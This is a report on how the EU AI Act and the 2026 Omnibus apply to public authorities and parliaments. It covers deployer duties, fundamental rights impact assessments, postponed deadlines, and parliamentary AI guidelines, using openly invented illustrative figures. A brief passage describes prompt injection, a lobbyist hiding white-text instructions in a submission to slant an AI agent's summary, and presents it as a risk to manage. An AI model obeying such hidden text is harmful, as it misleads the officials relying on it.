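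Then a backlog builds up, and an official uploads a day's 200 claims and asks the assistant to rank them by how likely they are to be ineligible, so colleagues can check the most doubtful first. The software has not changed, but the office is now using it to evaluate eligibility for benefits. The ranking also profiles the claimants, so the exemption is not available. Once the high-risk rules apply, this use will make the assistant a high-risk system.

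| Duty | Drafting letters | Ranking claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid banned practices | Yes | Yes |
| Support staff in learning about AI | Yes | Yes |
| Comply with data protection law | Yes | Yes, almost certainly including an impact assessment |
| Follow instructions, oversee and monitor the system, keep logs | No | Yes |
| Register the use and tell claimants about it | No | Yes |
| Assess the effect on fundamental rights | No | Yes |
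| Take on the provider's duties | No | Yes, if the office itself gave the assistant its new purpose |

The last row could be the most burdensome. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole Act, shows that a system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider specifies in the instructions, advertising and technical documentation. If the firm advertises its assistant for ranking benefit claims, the firm is the provider of a high-risk system and the office is only a deployer. But if the firm sells the assistant for general office work and the office uses it to rank claims, the office has changed the purpose and becomes the provider under Article 25. The office then has to manage the system's risks, test its accuracy, write the technical documentation and certify that the system complies.

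A welfare office could hardly do this without the firm's help. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment that also postponed the high-risk rules, therefore requires the original provider to hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. A firm that refuses can be fined. However, these duties don't apply if the firm has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A cautious firm has good reason to include that ban in its terms, and the office would then have to do the provider's work alone or stop ranking claims.

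The office may not notice that it has a decision to make, because authorities normally check legal requirements when they buy software or start a project, and here one official typed a new request into a tool the office already had. The duties still apply, so an authority with a general-purpose assistant needs to tell its staff which tasks are off limits.

### The duties of Article 26

If the office instead buys a version that the firm sells for ranking claims, it is only a deployer, and most of its duties are in Article 26.

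The office must follow the firm's instructions for use. If these limit the system to housing benefit, the office may not use it for disability benefit. It must also assign oversight of the system to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. Authority matters because an official who notices a wrong ranking but needs a manager's signature to change it will probably let most errors pass.

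Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) lists the continuing duties. The office must ensure the quality of the input data it controls and monitor how the system works. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the firm and the supervisory authority and suspend use. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Someone who challenges a refusal after seven months may find the evidence gone, so a careful office would keep the logs until the time for appeals has passed.

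Claimants have a right to know that the office uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. If the authority uses the system on its own employees, it must tell them and their representatives beforehand.

Public authorities, unlike most private deployers, must register their use of the system in an EU database. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, EU institutions must do the same. An authority may not use the system if it finds that the provider has not registered it. The entry includes a public summary of the fundamental rights impact assessment. Police, migration and border authorities use a closed section of the database and do not have to include the summary, so the public learns least about the uses that can lead to detention.

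### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires an assessment before a system's first use. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It covers every area of Annex III except critical infrastructure.

The assessment has six parts. The answers in the table are invented for the welfare office.

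| What the deployer must describe | The office's answer |
|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | The system ranks new housing benefit claims, and officials make extra checks on the top fifth |
| How long and how often it will use the system | One year, 200 claims on each of 240 working days, or 48,000 claims |
| Who is likely to be affected | All claimants, especially those who write in a second language |
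| The specific risks of harm to them | In a test on old claims, the system wrongly sent 4% of native speakers' valid claims for extra checks, and 10% of other people's |
| How people will oversee the system | One official checks 40 claims a day, about ten minutes each, and can overrule the ranking |
| What happens if the harm occurs | Claimants can complain to a named official, and the office stops using the system if the gap grows |

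If native speakers make 30,000 valid claims a year and non-native speakers make 6,000, the system will wrongly flag 1,200 of the first group and 600 of the second. Each of these 1,800 people might wait another month for the rent money. The office has to describe this risk, but Article 27 sets no limit on it. The office sends the results to the supervisory authority but does not have to wait for approval.

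To test for ethnic bias, an office needs to know claimants' ethnicity, but data protection law tightly restricts such data. The Omnibus makes this testing easier by letting deployers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias, if it is strictly necessary and no other data would work. They must delete the data afterwards.

Campaigners wanted a more demanding assessment. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards, and calls for active public participation. According to A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI 13*, the European Parliament's June 2023 version would also have required detailed plans for reducing the risks and a description of the harm likely to affect vulnerable groups. The final law only recommends consulting the people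 affected. A small town can't hold a public hearing for every piece of software, but talking to a few claimants and advice centres would cost little and might reveal problems that the test on old claims missed.

A bigger problem is that many organisations don't know how to do such an assessment. *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025), a report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), found that many of those who develop, sell and use AI in high-risk areas cannot systematically assess or reduce risks to rights. It also found low awareness of the different rights at stake. An office might consider privacy and discrimination, for example, but forget the right to challenge a decision. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, takes public authorities through the process in five phases. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's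 national human rights institutions, considers its members particularly well placed to advise.

### The draft template

On 16 November 2026, the AI Office published a draft questionnaire for these assessments, which it wrote with input from the Agency for Fundamental Rights. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* explains that the questions follow the six parts of Article 27. An accompanying notice gives guidance on which deployers must do an assessment, when, and how it relates to the provider's duties.

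Everyone covered by Article 27 will have to use the final template, send the completed version to the national market surveillance authority, and update it if any answers change. The Commission will turn the template into an online form. If a public authority has already done a data protection impact assessment, the Omnibus lets it refer to the relevant parts or copy them in.

A common template should make assessments easier to compare, which is hard to do with developers' Model Reports. It could also encourage officials to fill it in without thinking, especially since the Act allows a deployer to rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases. If 300 towns buy the same ranking software, the other 299 might reuse the first town's answers, even where far more of their residents write in a second language.

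The Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027. It also asked deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try the draft on one of their own systems. These trials should reveal more than written comments would about which questions officials can't answer.

### Why the duties moved to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk rules, including Articles 26 and 27, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal nine days earlier, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It postponed the rules for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. For AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device in a public hospital, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

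The European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons for moving the original date: the technical standards that providers need to show compliance were late, and so was the appointment of national authorities. They considered the increased costs of keeping that date unjustified.

The first reason is strong for providers, who would have had to certify systems without knowing what the standards required. It is weaker for deployers, since a welfare office doesn't need a technical standard to work out who might lose their benefits. But it does need the provider's instructions and information about risks, and it would have had to start without a template.

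The second, less comfortable reason is that many of the public bodies that gain from the postponement belong to governments that missed the August 2025 deadline for member states to appoint their authorities.

Shortly after the Commission proposed the Omnibus, the Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) had called in its report for timely implementation. According to FRA, its director, Sirpa Rautio, welcomed simpler rules but "not at the expense of fundamental rights". The agency had finished its interviews before the proposal, so its findings don't measure the effects of a delay, and they could support arguments for or against one. If deployers don't know how to assess risks to rights, they need more time, but they may also put off learning until the law requires it. Any harm from waiting falls on the people the systems affect. At the error rates in the example, the office would wrongly single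 out another 2,400 valid claims in 16 months.

### What binds authorities in the meantime

The bans already apply. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, eight of them in force since February 2025. Several are aimed at things a government might do:

- social scoring, in which an authority treats people worse because of unrelated or minor behaviour;
- predicting that a particular person will commit a crime purely from a profile or personality traits;
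- recognising emotions in schools and workplaces;
- identifying people in public places with live facial recognition for law enforcement, apart from narrow exceptions such as searching for a kidnapping victim.

The ninth ban, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

The welfare office could break the first of these rules today by ranking claimants partly on their unpaid library fines, because it would be using unrelated behaviour against them. The postponement would not be a valid defence.

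The Act's transparency rules, which cover chatbots on public websites, have applied since 2 August 2026. Data protection law also restricts decisions made solely by a machine. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The same argument might apply to an office whose staff nearly always follow a machine's ranking.

The duty on staff knowledge also still applies, but the Omnibus weakened it. From February 2025, providers and deployers had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They must now take measures "to support the development" of it, and don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. The legislators argued that the old duty was a burden, particularly for small companies, which is a poor reason to relax it for a national tax authority.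 An online course that staff are free to skip might now be enough for officials who use an assistant to write letters. From December 2027, Article 26 will still require proper training for the people who oversee high-risk systems.

### National security and older systems

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. The American memorandum has a similar exclusion. Because the European exclusion requires exclusive use, the Act does apply if an intelligence service lends its facial recognition software to the police for burglary cases. But the Act does not define national security, and a government could stretch the term to cover, for example, the monitoring of protests. A supervisor would find this hard to challenge, because it would first have to establish its right to examine the system.

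The other large gap concerns systems already in use. A high-risk system that is on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly. If the system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. Systems intended for private companies have no such deadline, although the 2030 date is often described as a concession to governments. A bank could therefore use an unchanged credit-scoring system for decades without complying.

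The compliance deadline depends on when the first unit of a system went on the market. If a firm sells its ranking software to one town in November 2027, a second town can buy the same version in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply. The Omnibus kept the 2030 deadline but delayed the start of the rules by 16 months, so systems first sold in those months also qualify for the transition. An authority in a hurry therefore has a reason to buy before December 2027. The advantage may not last long for an assistant built on a general-purpose model, since replacing the model could well count as a significant change.

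AI systems in the EU's large migration and police databases, such as the Visa Information System, have until the end of 2030 to comply with the Act if they are in place by August 2027.

### Supervisors and fines

When the AI Office supervises a system, it has power over only the provider and deployers in the provider's corporate group, so a national authority would still supervise a welfare office that used ChatGPT. For policing, migration and the courts, the national authority must be a data protection authority or an equally independent body.

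Denmark gave most of the supervisory work to its Agency for Digital Government in a law of May 2025, with roles for its data protection authority and court administration. Italy chose its National Cybersecurity Agency as its main market surveillance authority in September 2025. Both agencies will have to supervise other parts of their own government. Other countries have been slower, and in August 2026 the European Commission was still reminding member states to appoint their authorities properly and give them enough resources.

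Equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents that the Act requires. Since the Omnibus, they have to request these documents through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. They keep any separate powers they have under other laws.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions' use of AI and personal data, can fine an institution up to €1.5 million for a banned practice and €750,000 for other breaches. For a large company, the maximums are €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a banned practice, and €15 million or 3% for other breaches.

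National authorities may face no fines, because Article 99 lets each member state decide how far to fine its public bodies. Article 99 sets a maximum fine of €15 million for breaches of Article 26 but does not list Article 27 among the breaches this covers, so any penalty for skipping the fundamental rights assessment also depends on national law. A supervisor can still order the welfare office to correct its use of the system or stop using it. Claimants who suspect a breach can complain to the supervisor even if the office has published nothing.

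## How the rules and guidance apply to parliaments, 2024 to 2026

Parliaments pass laws on AI, and most also use it. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an organisation of 183 national parliaments, collected data from 118 parliaments and chambers in 89 countries for its *World e-Parliament Report 2026*, according to the IPU's *Artificial intelligence* page. Preliminary results in the IPU's *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), the summary of a May 2026 meeting in Rome, put the share of parliaments using AI at 88%.

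The true share is probably lower. Fewer than half of the world's 269 parliamentary chambers took part, and a parliament with hardly any technology has less reason to answer a survey about it.

### What parliaments use AI for

COSAC's *45th Bi-annual Report*, from early 2026, gives more detail on the EU. COSAC is a conference of the committees that handle European affairs in the EU's parliaments. Of the 36 parliaments and chambers that answered, 27 had built or bought AI tools, four were considering it and five had no plans. Thirty answered a question about what the tools were for:

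| Purpose | Parliaments and chambers |
|---|---|
| Drafting or summarising documents | 18 |
| Research | 16 |
| Translation | 14 |
| Analysing legislative proposals | 5 |
| Tracking EU legislation | 2 |
| Managing letters from citizens | 0 |

Eleven also mentioned transcription when they described their tools in their own words. Both French chambers use AI to sort amendments. The Italian Senate has one program that recognises references to laws and another that helps staff process amendments. The Dutch Senate uses AI to spot unusual traffic on its network.

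The figure of zero for citizens' letters covers only official tools, and members run their own offices. Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026) describes a study of the less visible use outside official tools. At the Rome meeting, officials from 23 parliaments discussed "shadow AI", meaning staff and members using personal accounts or tools that the parliament has not approved. They considered it pervasive and growing.

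Rules on AI in parliaments have not kept up. In the COSAC survey, 20 parliaments and chambers had a team or department whose job included drafting AI guidelines or a strategy, though this does not mean they had either in place. Eight had nobody responsible for AI. *Governance, Data, Technology* (Rey, 2026), an analysis of the IPU's 2026 report, notes the IPU's admission that accountability for AI in parliaments "remains largely unaddressed".

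### Two sets of guidelines

Two organisations have written guidelines for parliaments, and neither set is binding.

The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British body that supports parliaments abroad, published the first in July 2024. A group of 22 scholars and parliamentary professionals from 16 countries spent eight months on it. Fitsilis, von Lucke and De Vrieze (2024) divide the 40 guidelines in *Guidelines for AI in Parliaments* into six groups: ten on ethics, nine on privacy and security, seven on designing and running systems, six on governance, five on training and three on artificial general intelligence, which they thought improbable. For each guideline, they explain why it matters, whether anyone has tried it and how a parliament could carry it out.

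The principles include a fundamental rights impact assessment. The AI Act requires one only for certain high-risk uses, so a parliament that followed this advice for its ordinary tools would go well beyond its legal obligations.

The IPU's guidelines followed in December 2024. Parliamentary staff wrote most of them, and the editors came from Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, the European Parliament and the IPU itself. The IPU's *About the Guidelines* page advises parliaments to start with small pilots, choose uses with clear benefits and manageable risks, and keep people firmly in control. Each parliament can adapt the guidelines to its own size and culture.

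Fitsilis and colleagues focus on restrictions and precautions that a parliament could turn into its own rules. The IPU also provides a procedure, with sample questions, that an official could start using right away.

### The IPU's risk cycle and its three questionnaires

The IPU divides risk management into five phases. Staff first identify the risks, mostly by questionnaire, then rank them in light of the parliament's AI policy and how much risk it is willing to take. Next they treat the risks, tell the people concerned, and monitor and review the system until they retire it.

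The sample questionnaires, from IPU's *Risk management* guidance, cover three points in a system's life:

| Stage | Who answers | Main questions | What the parliament decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The managers who want the system, together with the IT unit | What problem would it solve? Who might it harm? Would it conflict with any law or policy? Whose data would it use, and have they agreed? What expertise is missing? | Whether to start the project |
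| Development | The development team and the staff whose work the system supports | Are the data good enough? Could someone identify people in them? Which groups are underrepresented? Which false statements must the system avoid? Can it withstand failures and attacks? | Whether to continue, suspend or cancel |
| Operation | The same kind of staff, with the IT unit | Does anyone monitor the system continuously? Are there clear criteria for acceptable behaviour, and does the system meet them? What do users report? What has changed since development? | Whether to keep, correct or withdraw the system |

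Suppose a committee receives 12,000 public submissions on a housing bill and wants AI to summarise them. The figures are invented. In the first questionnaire, the committee's managers write that reading every submission, at ten minutes each, would take 2,000 hours, and that people who write in a minority language might lose out. The parliament authorises the project.

During development, the team tests the tool on old submissions that staff have already summarised. It misstates the writer's position in 3% of submissions in the main language and 12% of those in the minority language. The housing bill has 11,400 submissions in the main language and 600 in the minority language, so the team should expect 342 and 72 errors respectively.

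The IPU lists four ways to treat a risk. The parliament could avoid it by dropping the tool, or reduce it by having staff spend 100 hours reading all 600 minority-language submissions. It could also transfer the risk by hiring a company to do the work, or accept it. The parliament has staff read the 600 submissions and accepts the other 342 errors. Hiring a company would have helped least, because people whose views the committee misrepresented would still blame the committee.

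A year later, the supplier replaces the underlying model, and users complain that the summaries now leave out the personal stories. The third questionnaire should reveal the problem, since it covers user feedback and changes to the system.

The procedure is sensible but has several weaknesses. The IPU refers to a "risk score" from the second and third questionnaires, but the samples contain no points or pass mark, so two parliaments could give identical answers and reach opposite decisions. Canada's scored questionnaire has an awkward cut-off, but it commits a department to specific safeguards.

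Many of the development questions also suit a parliament that trains its own system better than one that buys an office assistant and never sees the training data. The process starts when a manager proposes a project, so nobody answers the questions when a member opens a personal chatbot account.

### Which uses the AI Act covers

The AI Act has no exemption for legislatures. Its definition of a deployer includes public authorities and other bodies, so a parliament in the EU has much the same duties as a welfare office that uses the same kind of system. But few parliamentary uses of AI are high-risk.

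| Parliamentary use | Rule in the AI Act | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing debates | No specific rule | Only the general duty to support staff in learning about AI |
| Summarising submissions | No specific rule for internal use; Article 50 if the parliament publishes the summary to inform the public | A notice that AI generated the text, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility |
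| Drafting amendments | No specific rule | Only the general duty |
| Running a chatbot for citizens | Article 50 | Telling people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious |
| Screening applicants for jobs in parliament | High-risk from December 2027 | The deployer duties described earlier, including human oversight, logs and a fundamental rights impact assessment |
| Influencing how people vote in elections or referendums | High-risk from December 2027 | The same deployer duties |

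Data protection law applies to all of these if they involve personal data.

If a member's assistant uses AI to draft a reply to a citizen, then reads and sends it, the chatbot rule does not apply, because the citizen is not dealing directly with a machine. If software answers by itself, the citizen is entitled to know that no person wrote the reply.

Legislating is not on the high-risk list. Software that helps a judge research the law and apply it to a case will be high-risk, but the same software will not be high-risk when a committee's lawyers use it to research a bill. The entry on voting covers only elections and referendums, so a tool that advises members how to vote on that bill is not on the list.

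A reasonable argument for treating courts more strictly than parliaments is that a judge's mistake falls directly on the person in front of her, whereas a mistake in a bill has to get past committees, opposing parties and a public vote. But these checks work only if somebody reads the text. The Italian Senate told COSAC that it worries about members using AI for procedural obstruction. If 5,000 machine-written amendments arrive the night before a vote, members may have to rely on machine-written summaries, and an error in a law can affect far more people than one in a judgment.

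### If a parliament retrains a model

Twelve of the parliaments and chambers in the COSAC survey had developed AI tools in-house, which can make them providers of systems as well as deployers. This changes very little for a program that sorts amendments. A parliament that provides a chatbot has to design the notice telling people they are dealing with AI itself, and one that provides a system for ranking job applicants will have the full set of provider duties.

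Becoming the provider of a *model* is much harder. Suppose a parliament retrains a 24-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of its debates. By the earlier formula, this takes 6 × (2.4 × 10^10) × 10^9, or about 1.4 × 10^20 operations. If the parliament does not know how much computation the original model took, the limit for a model below the upper tier is about 3.3 × 10^22 operations. The parliament would have to train on about 230 billion tokens to reach that limit, far more than its debates are likely to contain.

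So the parliament can retrain the model without taking on a model provider's duties, but retraining can still create risks. If the training text includes closed committee meetings, the model may repeat parts of them to users who had no access to the original files. Retraining can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A good time to check for both risks would be when using the IPU's development questionnaire, although its sample questions don't specifically mention either.

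### What three parliaments decided

In March 2024, Axios reported that the chief administrative officer of the US House of Representatives had banned staff from using Microsoft's Copilot, a commercial AI assistant, because it might leak House data to cloud services that the House had not approved. In September 2025, the House announced that it would give Copilot to staff, with stronger data protection.

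The European Parliament took a similar path. Politico reported in February 2026 that the Parliament had switched off built-in AI features on work devices because its IT department could not guarantee the security of data those features sent to the cloud. By July it was preparing its own platform. *‘Parliament has not been immune to AI slop’* (Collins, 2026) reports that the platform would give secure access to Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and ChatGPT, Mistral Small and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Llama, GPT-OSS and Mistral Small have downloadable parameters, so an institution can run them on its own servers and keep its documents there.

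Both decisions depended on where the data would go. But the risk parliaments named most often in the COSAC survey was inaccuracy, which 26 of 33 mentioned, compared with 22 for data protection and legal or ethical concerns. A secure server does not stop a model from inventing a treaty clause. The reversals therefore solved the problem that had led to the bans, but parliaments still have to rely on training and human checking to deal with inaccuracy.

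In November 2025, the administration of the Sejm, Poland's lower house, adopted binding rules on how its employees use AI in their work, instead of choosing particular products. The rules cover every tool, whether the administration built it, bought it or got it as part of its office software. An annex gives examples of permitted and forbidden uses. This approach should last longer than a ban on a named product, because suppliers keep adding AI to software that parliaments already have.

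### What is different about a legislature

The Sejm's rules bind employees but not members of parliament, who are elected and have no manager to discipline them for pasting a confidential draft into a chatbot. In Rome, several parliaments said some members had bought AI tools with their parliamentary allowances, outside any contract the institution had signed. The institutions were then responsible for purchases they had not planned. Under the AI Act, a member who chooses and controls a tool for official work may well be its deployer personally, since the Act excludes only private, non-professional use.

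Members have also mostly gone without training. Of the 36 parliaments and chambers in the COSAC survey, 25 had trained staff, but only seven had trained members as well.

Parliaments hold many documents that some people may read but that can't be published yet. Suppose a committee clerk asks an AI office assistant to write a briefing for visitors. The assistant searches every file the clerk can open, finds an unpublished draft report and copies a paragraph from it. The parliament has then broken its own publication rules, even though nobody hacked anything. Officials at the Rome meeting suggested labelling sensitive documents so that AI tools ignore them. This works only if the labels are reliable. If staff forget to label 2% of 50,000 confidential files, the assistant can still use 1,000 of them.

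A parliament also invites text from people who want to influence it. That makes prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will process, an especially awkward risk. A lobbyist could add a line in white type to a submission on the housing bill, telling the agent to describe the proposal as popular with tenants. A clerk reading the page would not see it, and a general promise of "human oversight" in a policy would not catch it. The IPU meeting's answer was to decide who will supervise an agent, how and at which points before using it, and to make that supervision part of the working process.

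Dependence on suppliers is a problem for other public bodies too, but parliaments also legislate on the companies they buy from. Three of the four companies whose models Collins lists for the European Parliament's platform are American, and one of these, Meta, has refused to sign the EU's Code. In November 2026, the Parliament voted by 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution calling on EU institutions to prioritise European AI tools, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). The Parliament also insisted in the resolution that AI must not replace human political responsibility.

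A supplier can disrupt a parliament's work without any political motive. Two weeks before the Rome meeting, one company switched off a model that a parliament was using, and the parliament had to find, test and validate another at short notice. The officials in Rome did not think complete independence was realistic, and recommended using commercial models where appropriate, with stricter requirements for sensitive data and a plan for losing access.

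The hardest problem is keeping parliaments independent of government. National supervisors of the AI Act often belong to the executive, which parliament is supposed to hold to account. If a government agency could demand the logs of a tool that an opposition party uses to draft amendments, it might learn the party's strategy before the debate. The Act protects courts from this kind of interference. Supervision must not affect judges' independence, and the European Data Protection Supervisor has no authority over the EU's Court of Justice when it acts as a court. Neither protection extends to parliaments. National constitutions may protect them instead, and the danger is small as long as drafting amendments is not classified as high-risk.

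### Binding rules or self-regulation?

The first argument for binding rules is that voluntary guidelines have limited reach. They cover projects that someone has proposed, but much of the AI use in parliaments is informal. They also depend on capacity that many parliaments lack. Parliaments with the least technology have almost no AI governance, according to the Rome summary, and most others have added the work to existing jobs. A parliament can endorse all 40 of the Westminster Foundation's guidelines and carry out none of them, and outsiders might not know.

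Parliaments also have less standing to demand that others take care with AI if they don't do so themselves. The IPU's *Risks and challenges for parliaments* describes them as both users and regulators of AI, with a responsibility to lead by example.

The main argument for letting parliaments regulate themselves is independence. If the EU added legislating to the high-risk list, an agency under a minister could gain the power to examine the opposition's drafting tools or order it to stop using them. The deployer's assessment would also be poorly suited to parliaments. A welfare office can estimate how many claimants a wrong ranking will hurt, but a committee drafting a tax law would have to count everyone as affected, which would give it little help in deciding what to do.

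Prohibition also has a practical weakness, because staff who have no good official tool tend to use an unofficial one secretly. One parliament represented at the Rome meeting built a library of approved connections for its staff's unofficial tools, so that the data would at least pass through systems it had tested.

Self-regulation by parliaments can be demanding. According to the IPU's *Innovation Tracker*, Bahrain's lower house was among the first legislative bodies to have its management of AI certified against an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. Certification covers how an institution manages AI, not whether any particular summary or amendment is correct.

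Parliaments already bind their members through rules of procedure, which a speaker or committee can enforce without involving a minister, so the choice is less stark than it looks. A parliament could use these rules to require members to disclose when AI has drafted a bill or amendment, to keep unpublished papers out of unapproved tools, and to name the person responsible for each system. The IPU already recommends rules on disclosure. Rey argues that elected members should take part in decisions about AI for political work such as drafting, and that a parliament should make clear what members and staff are each responsible for.

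This seems the better route, but a majority may not enforce rules that embarrass its own members. Publishing the completed questionnaires would help. If the parliament in the earlier example did this, as Canadian departments publish the results of theirs, tenants could see that it had accepted 342 errors in its summaries and ask their representatives why.
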